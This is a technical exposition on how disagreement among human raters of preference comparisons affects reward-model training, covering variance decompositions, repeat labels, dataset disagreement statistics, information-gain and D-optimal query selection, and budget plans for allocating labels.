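Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found a similar contrast when training models on random subsets of the labels in ChaosNLI, from 3 to 100 per item. In that dataset, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. About ten labels per item gave most of the possible improvement in predicting the distribution of people's answers, but predicting which items people disagreed about most took 20 to 50. The models could learn from patterns across more than 2,000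 training items, so these figures don't show how many labels one item needs by itself. The numbers for preferences may also differ.

Measures designed to detect opposed camps also need larger panels. Zhang and Çöltekin warn that standard tests for two peaks in a distribution are unstable with about five raters, so they proposed their simpler index. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied a measure that compares the height of secondary peaks with that of the main one. It is undefined for two raters and of little use for three. They estimate that up to 20 raters per item are enough to attribute polarization to groups such as men and women, but many datasets have only three to five.

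### Stable differences and inconsistent raters

Even a perfect estimate of the variance does not show what causes it. The variance is 0.25 if half the raters always choose A and half always choose B, but also if every rater tosses a coin. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of single, anonymous choices can distinguish these cases. Any test based on such choices will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the two populations.

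Asking the same person again does separate them. Let each rater have a personal probability, qᵣ, of choosing A on this comparison. The total variance then has two parts:

q(1 − q) = (variance of qᵣ across raters) + (average of qᵣ(1 − qᵣ))

The first part comes from stable differences between people and the second from inconsistency within each person. If D₂ is the chance that two different raters disagree, and D₁ is the chance that one rater gives two different answers, then

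stable part = (D₂ − D₁) / 2

The table applies this to four populations that would all produce an even split.

| Population | D₂ | D₁ | Stable part | Inconsistent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half choose it 20% of the time | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Everyone has a passing preference that changes at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
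| Everyone sees a tie but has to pick a side | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

A tie option can distinguish the last two populations, but repeat labels can't. Saravanan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting both kinds of data, perhaps on a small subset of comparisons. Their formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given that rater's stable preference. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it, D₁ will be too low and the stable part too high.

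The researchers tested their method only on simulated labels, with 512 single choices for each comparison and up to 64 repeats, which is more than anyone will collect for ordinary training data. A more realistic use is to estimate how much of the disagreement across a whole dataset comes, on average, from stable differences between raters and how much from raters' inconsistency.

Studies that do ask people twice find a lot of inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where only one answer drew on personal information. Three days later, ten people judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 repeats. Ignoring ties, a rater with a fixed 80% chance of choosing one side would be equally consistent, as in the second row of the table.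 Choices first called "much better" were more stable than those called "slightly better" (74% against 59%), although with so few repeats this difference could be chance. Participants judged answers to their own queries, so there is no second rater to compare with and D₂ is unknown.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, where people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. One person scored an offer of help in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the first person had no real preference to report, while the second may have seen the answer as balanced on one day and evasive on another. They studied 44 exact repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 were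 like the first case and 14 like the second. Because they selected these repeats for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how common inconsistency is. Scores may also be less stable than comparisons.

Removing inconsistent raters reduces random variation, but it can also shift the average judgement. In a second dataset, on the harmfulness of prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

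Repeats also miss one kind of disagreement that better instructions might remove. Some raters may take "helpful" to mean informative, and others emotionally supportive. Each group would answer consistently, so the formula would count the difference between them as stable.

Without repeats, researchers can look for raters who differ in the same way across many items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies this approach to a language inference dataset and attributes more of the disagreement to stable tendencies of individual raters than to items that everyone found hard. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability while allowing different groups to have different correct answers, but it requires each rater's group as input. Both methods depend on rater identities, and they describe a rater's general habits better than their view of a particular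 comparison.

### How common disagreement is

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they obtained and released the individual labels behind the published averages. Its raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, so the researchers used the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. Taking the difference cancels out a rater's general leniency, but a rater who uses more of the scale will still appear to have stronger preferences.

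A comparison counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. A stricter category required strong preferences on both sides.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per comparison | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging | about 39% | 24% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
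| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

If every comparison divided people 90:10 and raters could not call a tie, four raters would split on 34% of comparisons. The 39% figure therefore does not mean that people have stably different preferences on 39% of comparisons. Strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain as occasional slips, so the 11% and 15% figures for those comparisons are probably better guides to serious disagreement. The figures also depend on how disagreement is defined. Jha's 50.1% for MultiPref's two experts must include milder differences, because it is higher than the 39% for all four raters.

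Published agreement statistics can overstate how much a dataset's raters agreed. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each comparison and removed comparisons where these were far apart, and to 0.878 after they also removed those with an average near zero. Much of this increase follows automatically from removing disagreement. The filtering also makes the cleaned dataset useless for studying contested comparisons.

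A coefficient such as kappa describes a whole dataset and can't rank individual comparisons. He et al. found that six raters' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale for nearly half of one set of software change descriptions, which an overall coefficient doesn't show. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the spread of labels alongside the coefficient. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss's kappa when a larger group labels every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when different raters label different items.

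### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues also read samples of diverging comparisons and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A comparison could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request allows different interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
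| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Views about what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Raters often favour longer answers on average, but individuals differ in how much detail they want. Refusals and safety were much more common causes in MultiPref, which shows how much the mix of prompts affects the results.

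Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers and had no repeat labels from the raters. Even when two answers differ in length, a panel may disagree because one rater was careless. Assigning the categories also requires judgement. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 comparisons from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6.

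Another possible explanation for disagreement is that the two answers are similar in quality. Jha tested this indirectly by grouping MultiPref comparisons by the difference in overall quality between the two models that wrote the answers. The expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of comparisons between closely matched models and on 51% of those between widely separated ones. Similar answer quality is therefore unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, but the result doesn't rule it out as a cause, because a better model can still give a worse answer to a particular prompt.

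Mokhova and colleagues reduced the role of correctness by pairing working solutions to the same programming problem that differ in features such as the number of comments or the division into functions. Three experts labelled each of the 2,944 comparisons. For a function that generates Fibonacci numbers, one expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version and the other two preferred the sparse one. The researchers also asked some experts to explain their slight preferences, and these explanations are more direct evidence of a cause than inferences drawn later from the answers. But three labels are too few to show how programmers in general would divide on any one comparison, and HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, with at most five, have the same limitation.

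Kraus and Kroll advise that designers can reduce some disagreement with clearer instructions, practice rounds and shorter sessions, but they warn against pushing for too much agreement. In one project on television violence, researchers pursued agreement so intently that their categories grouped *America's Funniest Home Videos* with the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters agreed because they followed the same rules, but few viewers would have shared their judgement.

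## What a label on a contested comparison can teach

The simplest argument for querying contested comparisons is that raters' answers to uncontested ones are predictable. If ten raters have all preferred the right answer to an easy sum, an eleventh will almost certainly agree, and the reward model will learn almost nothing from that label. When raters split evenly, the next rater's choice is unpredictable, so the label at least adds new information.

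However, an unpredictable label can be uninformative. A label chosen by coin toss is as unpredictable as a label can be, but it contains no information about the two answers. A selection rule therefore has to separate model uncertainty from label noise.

### Splitting the variance of a prediction

Suppose that several reward models fit the existing labels about equally well, and that each one predicts the probability that the next rater will choose A. Call these predictions pₖ and their average p̄. The ensemble as a whole expects a label for A with probability p̄, so the variance of the next label is p̄(1 − p̄). Each model on its own expects a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ), and the average of these is

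average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) = p̄ − average of pₖ²

The variance of the predictions themselves is

variance of pₖ = average of pₖ² − p̄²

Adding the two lines cancels the average of pₖ² and leaves p̄ − p̄², so

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) + variance of pₖ

The first term on the right is the label noise the models predict, and the second is ensemble disagreement. The equation is a case of the law of total variance, which *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) applies to one possible label at a time. The table shows the split for two comparisons and three models.

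| Models' probabilities for A | Total variance | Expected label noise | Ensemble disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The ensemble's average prediction is even odds in both cases, but a label can change the models' predictions only for the second comparison.

Rater disagreement corresponds to the noise term. With enough data and a suitable model, every pₖ would approach q, the share of all raters who would choose A. Ensemble disagreement would then approach zero, and the noise term would approach q(1 − q), which is rater disagreement. A panel of raters therefore estimates the variance that would remain after such training. If the raters split 90:10 on the second comparison, its rater disagreement is only 0.09. A selection rule based on rater disagreement alone would then prefer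 the first comparison, even though the models have nothing left to learn from it.

### Information gain

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a selection rule. They wrote information gain as

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)

where H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. The rule favours comparisons for which the ensemble as a whole is unsure while each model is confident. Houlsby and colleagues called it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, and the disagreement in the name is among models.

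Both comparisons in the table have H(p̄) = 1 bit. In the first, each model's entropy is also 1 bit, so the gain is zero. In the second, the models' entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65, so the gain is 0.35 bits.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The belief in each model starts at one third. If the rater chooses A, the rule multiplies each belief by the probability that the model gave to A, and after rescaling the beliefs are 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. Their entropy falls from 1.58 bits to 1.23. In the first comparison, all three models gave the label the same probability, so the beliefs stay at one third whichever option the rater chooses. The formula is useful because engineers can compute it from the models' predictions, without retraining on each possible answer.

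A rule that uses only the first term, H(p̄), ignores label noise, and Houlsby and colleagues note that such rules can keep querying the noisiest points. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that volume removal, a rule then popular in robotics, gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical behaviours. With two options, the rule ranks queries by p̄(1 − p̄). In their example, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal has it ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A perfect answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but nobody can tell the two movements apart. Information gain gives identical options a score of zero, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports fewer wrong answers to the questions information gain selects, especially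 early on.

Ensemble disagreement, the 2017 rule, is close to information gain but can rank comparisons differently. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives an approximation that, for two options, becomes

information gain ≈ variance of pₖ / (2p̄(1 − p̄))

in nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. Candidates 1 and 2 in the Hopper example had the same ensemble disagreement, but the information gain is 0.007 bits for the first, the nearly certain one, and 0.002 for the second, the one at even odds. Models that differ by a few percentage points are easier to tell apart when raters nearly always agree, because there is less noise to hide the difference.

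Sale and colleagues want a measure of model uncertainty to stay the same when every prediction shifts by an equal amount. Variance has this property, but information gain does not, as the Hopper candidates show. Variance may well be the better measure for describing what the models don't know, but the shift should count when choosing queries because it changes how much one label can reveal.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that choosing queries by information gain, as BALD does, is best for learning a model's parameters from the next label, but that a designer who wants the lowest final error needs a different rule.

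### Separating noise from ignorance

A single prediction does not show how much of its uncertainty is label noise. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proves this for numerical measurements. If a model predicts a bell curve with a certain variance, any division of that variance into noise and the model's ignorance fits the prediction equally well. Likewise, a prediction of 0.5 for a comparison may mean that raters would split evenly, or that they would all prefer the same answer but the model does not know which.

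Labels from several raters can distinguish these cases, and this is probably the best use of rater disagreement in choosing queries. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a comparison of two familiar jokes and for a comparison of a right and a wrong translation from a rare language, so the total variance is 0.25 for each. If forecast rater disagreement is 0.25 for the jokes and 0.02 for the translations, subtracting it leaves 0 for the jokes and 0.23 for the translations, so the translations should get the label. With this method, high rater disagreement counts against a query. Gruber and colleagues describe a method with the same logic, which compares a model's uncertainty with forecast disagreement.

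*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) makes a similar correction without consulting several raters. Its algorithm discards pairs whose average entropy across the models exceeds 0.6 nats, then selects among the rest by ensemble disagreement. If the models agree with one another, this removes every pair with a prediction between 0.29 and 0.71. In the table above, the filter would discard the first comparison, which has an average entropy of 0.69 nats, and keep the second, which has 0.45. The filter brought only a small improvement, late in training. But the labels came from a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same comparison, so they contained no noise for the filter to avoid. Its value with human raters is still unknown.

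Methods like this depend on how well the models' noise estimates follow real disagreement. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on photographs of faces that several people had labelled with emotions. The rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.66 for the noise term and 0.59 for model uncertainty, so the two terms appear to overlap considerably. Ambiguous faces may be unlike most of the training data, or split labels may have made the models' predictions diverge, as can happen when each model trains on its own resample of the data.

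Results for emotions in text are weaker. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), the correlation was about 0.5 on the validation data but only 0.34 to 0.42 on the test data. It was calculated across 23 emotion categories, so it is weak evidence about individual texts. BALD selects by estimated information gain, and that estimate is only as good as the model's uncertainty estimates. In the same study, selection by BALD collapsed, while random selection and selection by entropy remained stable.

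Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, avoided the estimation problem by generating images from a model whose exact class probabilities they could compute. A classifier needed fewer labels when they chose queries by the exact gap between these probabilities and its predictions than when they used rules that mix label noise with the classifier's ignorance. This supports the theory, but the conditions were favourable. On one of their two image sets, the best possible classifier is wrong only 0.23% of the time, and preference data are much noisier.

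A rule can also be too strict about avoiding noisy examples. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) found that selecting purely by model uncertainty left too few noisy examples for the model to learn how noisy they were. A hybrid rule that gave the noise term some weight did better on all three datasets. Those tasks involved predicting numbers, but the same should hold for reward models. A designer who wants the model to predict that raters will split 50:50 on a certain kind of joke needs some labels on such jokes.

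### The case for near-ties

A label on the first comparison in the table would add no information because the models have already converged on 0.5. Before they converge, comparisons that split raters can be the most informative. The precise reason follows from the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose that an answer's score is a weight w times some feature of the answer, such as the number of worked examples it contains. If the feature differs by Δ between the two answers, the score difference is d = wΔ. The slope of the loss with respect to d is p − y, so its slope with respect to w is (p − y)Δ. The average square of this slope is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label determines w. Since the average of (p − y)² is the variance of the label,

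Fisher information = p(1 − p) × Δ²

If all raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores, p(1 − p) equals rater disagreement. So among comparisons with the same difference in features, a label on the one that divides raters most gives the most information about the weight.

Labels on a contested comparison teach more about the score difference because the logistic function is steepest in the middle. Raising the difference from 0 to 0.2 moves the expected vote from 50% to 55%. Raising it from 4 to 4.2 moves the vote only from 98.2% to 98.5%, a change that only a very large panel could detect. With 100 labels, the standard error of the score difference is about 0.20 for an even split and 0.46 for a 95:5 split. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this with chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about the strength of either.

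Near-ties are even more attractive when the goal is to predict the winner of every comparison. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* starts from the confidence interval for each score difference. If a wide interval lies entirely above zero, the winner is already clear, and narrowing the interval would not change the prediction. A narrower interval that includes zero leaves the winner open. The paper's simpler algorithm therefore queries the comparison with the largest value of

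(half the width of the confidence interval) − |estimated score difference|

Concentrating labels on near-ties can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose 100 comparisons each depend on a separate weight, with a score difference of 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly has to give every comparison as many labels as the hardest one needs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, that takes about 10,000 labels, while a rule that concentrates on the near-tie needs about 200.

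This result depends heavily on the goal. About half of the 200 labels go to the near-tie, and they show only that 52.5% of raters prefer one answer. A policy that learned the opposite preference would lose very little. The proof also assumes that no score difference is exactly zero, because a comparison that divides raters evenly has no winner.

### Why near-duplicates teach so little

The Fisher information has a second factor, Δ², which rater disagreement doesn't measure. Raters can split evenly on two answers because the answers are almost the same, in which case Δ is tiny. The table gives the information per label when the true weight is 0.5, and the approximate number of labels needed to estimate that weight with a standard error of 0.1.

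| Feature gap Δ | Score difference | Raters who agree | Rater disagreement | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 51% | 0.250 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.79 | 130 |
| 4.8 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 1.76 | 57 |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1.13 | 88 |
| 12 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.36 | 280 |

A rule based on rater disagreement would pick the first row, which is by far the worst choice. One label on the distinct pair in the second row is worth about 300 labels on the near-duplicates.

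In this example, when engineers can choose a gap of any size, a label gives the most information at a score difference of about 2.4. Roughly 92% of raters agree at that gap, so most people would call the comparison clear. A label gives less information at smaller gaps because the two answers being compared are too alike, and at larger gaps because raters hardly ever choose the lower-scored answer.

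Finding that peak requires knowing the weight in advance. If the true weight is 1 instead of 0.5, the pair with a gap of 4.8 yields only 0.19, while the pair with a gap of 2 yields 0.42. Early in training, when the weight is very uncertain, a moderate gap is safer.

The Fisher argument and information gain fit together. When the models' predictions are close to one another, the variance of pₖ is about [p(1 − p)]² times the variance of the models' score differences. Putting this into the earlier approximation gives, in nats,

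information gain ≈ ½ × p(1 − p) × variance of d across models

The value of a label depends on rater disagreement multiplied by the models' variance on the score difference, so a contested comparison has no value if the models already agree on that difference. The variance also differs much more between comparisons than rater disagreement does. Among the pairs in the table, increasing the feature gap from 0.1 to 2 multiplies the variance by 400. A 90:10 comparison has 36% of the rater disagreement of an even split, so it is the better query whenever its variance is at least 2.8 times as large.

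The case for querying contested comparisons is stronger for real answers because they have many features. Suppose accuracy and brevity each have a weight of 0.5, and answer A is 2 points more accurate while answer B is 2 points briefer. The answers are very different, but their total scores are equal, so raters split evenly. The information a label on this pair gives about the difference between the two weights is 0.25 × 2² = 1.0. With more extreme trade-offs, the information grows while the vote stays at 50:50, so the peak at 92% agreement applies only when a larger feature gap also means a larger score difference.

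However, the same label gives no information about the sum of the weights. To learn that, engineers need a pair in which one answer is 2 points better on both features. About 88% of raters will prefer the better answer, and each label provides 0.42 units of information about the sum. If engineers queried only evenly split pairs, they would learn how raters trade accuracy against brevity, but not how strongly raters care about either. That strength matters later, when engineers weigh the policy's score against the KL penalty.

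Shen and colleagues account for this with D-optimality, a rule from the statistics of experimental design. The rule adds up the information matrices of all comparisons in a batch and favors the batch whose total has the largest determinant. Two copies of the trade-off pair have a determinant of zero because they leave the sum of the weights unknown. One trade-off pair and one clear pair have a determinant of 1.68. Shen and colleagues use the outputs of the reward model's second-to-last layer as features and estimate p(1 − p) from the current model's predictions.

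They conclude that a good set of comparisons covers a wide range of features and has moderate differences in reward. For any fixed pair of features, the formula favours zero difference in reward, so the advantage of moderate differences comes from the feature gap, as in the one-weight example. In a two-dimensional illustration, selection by entropy picked pairs of points with similar rewards, much as random selection did, while D-optimality spread its comparisons out and often compared many points with a single anchor. D-optimality also performed better in their experiments with language models.

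Their rule does not use a panel of raters. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the reward model's prediction already forecasts rater disagreement without extra ratings. Measuring the disagreement directly helps mainly where that forecast is wrong.

### When raters do not share one score

Rater disagreement tracks the information in a label only if raters differ solely through Bradley–Terry noise around a shared score. Carelessness alone can make a comparison look more useful while making its label less informative. Suppose 95% of raters would agree on a comparison, but each rater answers at random 10% of the time. Rater disagreement rises from 0.048 to 0.086, while the information about the score difference falls by more than half, from 0.048 to 0.021.

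Differences in values cause a more serious problem. Suppose half the raters like formal answers and half dislike them, with weights of +2 and −2. When one answer is a point more formal than the other, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second will choose it, so the overall vote is 50:50. A reward model with one shared weight will learn a weight of zero. After 1,000 such labels, the formula gives a standard error of only 0.06, so the estimate will be precise even though it describes none of the raters.

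Neither kind of disagreement can fix this. All the models in an ensemble will predict 0.5, so they will barely disagree and the algorithm will stop requesting labels. A rule based on rater disagreement will keep requesting them, but each new batch will lead to the same useless weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures both kinds of disagreement but still treats several people's ratings as noisy samples of a single reward.

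The remedy is a model that can represent the groups. Sale and colleagues list omitted variables among the sources of label noise, and here the omitted variable is the rater's identity. Once the model includes it, more labels can reduce part of what looked like noise. If a new rater chooses the formal answer, the probability that they belong to the first group rises from 50% to 88%, and a second such choice on a similar comparison raises it to 98%. The first label provides an average of 0.47 bits of information about the rater's group. A comparison on which both groups vote the same way would provide no information about it.

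So an even split among raters can be worthless to a model with one score shared by all raters, but valuable to a model that learns what different raters want. The second model learns from stable differences between people, which the formula for repeated labels separates from each person's inconsistency.

Sometimes no set of shared scores can fit the votes. Suppose that a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit for the Bradley–Terry model is to give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for every pair. More labels won't reduce this error of 17 percentage points. Disagreement within the ensemble won't reveal it either, because all the models make the same error.

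## Deciding where the next label goes

After the first round of labels, raters will have disagreed on some pairs, and a designer with a fixed budget must decide what to do about them. The designer can buy another vote on a contested pair, send it to an expert, rewrite the instructions, keep the split as a record of a real difference between people, or leave the pair alone and spend the money on new ones. The best choice depends mostly on why the raters disagreed.

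| Likely cause | Typical signs | Best next step |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One dissenter, who gives no good reason | Ask one or two more raters |
| Missing knowledge | Raters skip the pair or overlook a factual error | Ask an expert |
| Unclear instructions | Raters' reasons assume different tasks | Rewrite the instructions and relabel a sample |
| Different tastes or values | Strong preferences on both sides, with the same people on the same side of similar pairs | Keep every vote with the rater's identity, then stop |
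| Nearly equal answers | Ties and slight preferences | Buy labels for new pairs |

Two or three votes rarely reveal the cause, so it helps to ask raters for a one-line reason, at least on pairs that split.

Clearer instructions have the widest effect, because they improve every later label. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), ten professional raters first labelled about 50 items from each dataset, and the researchers used the raters' questions to settle the guidelines. Five raters then labelled each of the 1,500 items in a dataset. The pilot took about 500 labels per dataset, which is reasonable before collecting 7,500 more but would use a sixth of a 3,000-label budget. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a way to find unclear rules with fewer human labels. Several AI models label the items, and experts revise the written guidelines where the models disagree.

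When raters disagree because their tastes differ, more labels on the same pair only give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer each option, and few designers need that precision for a single pair.

In *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels*, Vembu and Zilles (2016) treat disagreement as a sign that an item is hard and give it less weight in training, so that the model learns mainly from easy examples. That makes sense if every item has one right answer, but with preferences it would give less weight to the pairs on which people want different things.

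A plan for 3,000 labels might look like this.

1. Give 30 pairs to five raters each, collect their reasons, and fix the instructions (150 labels).
2. Label 1,500 new pairs once (1,500 labels).
3. Buy a second label for a random 300 of those pairs (300 labels). If raters split on 30% of them, that yields about 90 contested pairs and an estimate of the split rate that is accurate to within a few points.
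4. Sort the contested pairs by likely cause, and buy a third label only where a slip or missing knowledge seems likely (at most 90 labels).
5. Spend the remaining 960 or so in batches, choosing each time between new pairs and second labels on old pairs that a model expects to be contested.

The proportions are a rough judgement. The random sample in step 3 matters more, because collecting second labels only for suspicious pairs would make disagreement look more common than it is.

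### What 3,000 labels buy

Suppose two raters disagree on 30% of pairs, and every pair divides people in the same ratio. The ratio must then be about 82:18, since 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.30. The table compares three simple ways to use the whole budget. The last column shows how much information the labels provide about which answer in each pair is more popular, assuming the pairs are unrelated and either answer could win.

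| Plan | Pairs | Majority vote is right | Pairs seen to split | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 3,000 | 82% | none | 935 |
| Three labels each | 1,000 | 91% | 450 | 641 |
| Two labels, and a third if they split | 1,304 | 91% | 391 | 780 |

A third label cannot overturn two that agree, so collecting one only when the first two disagree gives the same majorities as collecting three for every comparison, with 77% as many labels. Labeling each comparison once gives the most information overall, but no information about rater disagreement.

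The value of each successive label explains these totals. The first label on a pair gives 0.31 bits and the second gives 0.19. If the two agree, a third adds only 0.06. If they disagree, they cancel out, and a third label gives 0.31 bits, as much as the first label on a new pair. The plan's drawback is therefore the second label, which gives less information than a first label on a new pair, but which a designer has to collect on every pair to find out which ones split.

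This conclusion assumes that all pairs are equally divisive. A 30% split rate could also arise if half the pairs divided people evenly and the other half divided them 95:5. In that case, about five in six of the observed splits would come from the evenly divided pairs, where neither answer is more popular, so most of the third labels would be wasted. Raters' reasons and preference strengths help by suggesting which kind of split the designer is looking at.

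Buying a third label only when the first two disagree also distorts the recorded vote shares. In the 82:18 example, the more popular answer's recorded share would average 85%, because a pair with two matching votes never gets a third vote that might have disagreed. Anyone training on vote shares can avoid this by using only the first two votes on each pair.

### When breadth beats repetition

The noisier the labels, the less a designer loses by repeating them. By the same calculation, if raters pick the more popular answer 98% of the time, a second label on the same pair is worth 11% as much as a first label on a new pair. The figure is 62% when they pick it 82% of the time and 96% when they pick it 60% of the time. A new pair is always worth more than a repeat label in this simple model, but in real projects the supply of good pairs may be limited, and a neural network can memorise wrong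 labels instead of averaging them out.

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, offer a rule that puts old and new items on one scale. Their algorithm gives each item a score that estimates how likely its current best label is to be right, and the items with the lowest scores get the next labels. For a comparison with two options and equally reliable raters, the score is

score = [m × p + r × ½ + r × (F × P + G × (1 − P))] / [m + r × (1 + F + G)]

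Here p is the model's probability for the leading answer, F and G are the numbers of votes for and against it, and P is how often a typical rater agrees with the consensus. The weights m and r reflect how reliable the model and the raters have been so far. For a new pair, F and G are zero. The r × ½ term pulls the score towards even odds when there are few votes. The table uses m = 1, r = 0.5 and P = 0.8.

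| Pair | Model's probability for its favourite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten votes, split five to five | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Two votes that split | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| New | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| One vote, which agrees with the model | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| One vote, which contradicts the model | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| New | 0.9 | 0.77 |

The rule ranks pairs with one vote sensibly. At the same model confidence, it ranks a new pair above one where the rater and the model agree, and it gives priority to rechecking a label that contradicts a confident model. But it ranks the pair with ten evenly split votes first, even though one more vote there can change little.

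Goh and Mueller wanted fundamentally difficult items to lose priority once they had many labels. That can work with ten classes, because a new item can score close to 0.1 and go ahead of an item stuck between two classes, which stays near 0.4. With two options, no score can fall below 0.5, so an evenly contested comparison stays near the front of the queue however many votes it receives. A designer who uses this rule for preferences should set a maximum number of votes per pair.

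Goh and Mueller tested ActiveLab on two classification tasks. The first was choosing one of four directions for a robot from sensor readings, with labels from a program that was wrong 15% of the time. The second was classifying photographs from CIFAR-10H, with real human labels. The robot task began with 500 labelled items and 1,500 unlabelled ones, and the photograph task with 1,000 and 4,000. The baselines included random choice, random choice that labels every new item before relabelling any, entropy, and disagreement within an ensemble. Averaged over five runs, ActiveLab trained more accurate classifiers than all the baselines, but Goh and Mueller show the gains as curves and don't give their size.

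Another experiment on the robot data compared ActiveLab with a method that used entropy to choose only new items. ActiveLab did as well or better at every error rate, and its lead grew as labels became noisier. Goh and Mueller conclude that relabelling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. In the budget example, 18% of single labels go against the majority, which is close to that threshold. The two methods also scored items differently, so relabelling may not explain the whole gain. Goh and Mueller note that their result contradicts a 2014 study by Lin and colleagues, which lacked an effective rule for choosing what to relabel.

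Gruber and colleagues point out that relabelling methods treat disagreement as error. The evidence therefore supports relabelling to catch labelling mistakes, but it provides little information about pairs on which people have different tastes.

### Forecasting disagreement

*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) forecasts rater disagreement with a language model that has a separate output head (a small final layer) for each rater. The heads share the rest of the network, and each learns only from its own rater's labels. Each head predicts its rater's vote on a new item, and the variance of the predicted votes is the forecast.

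The calculation resembles ensemble disagreement, except that each head predicts a different person's votes, whereas all members of an ensemble predict the same thing. The distinction is less clear early in training, when heads may differ only because some raters have labelled too few comparisons.

Wang and Plank compared this "vote variance" with the entropy of the heads' combined prediction, the entropy of each head on its own, a mixture of the two entropies, and random choice. If three heads give one label a probability of 0.9 and three give it 0.1, the combined prediction is 0.5, the same as if all six heads had predicted 0.5. Combined entropy therefore does not distinguish a predicted split between people from uncertainty about every person's label. Vote variance is highest for the predicted split, but it counts only which label each head gives the higher probability, so six heads at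 0.51 count as unanimous.

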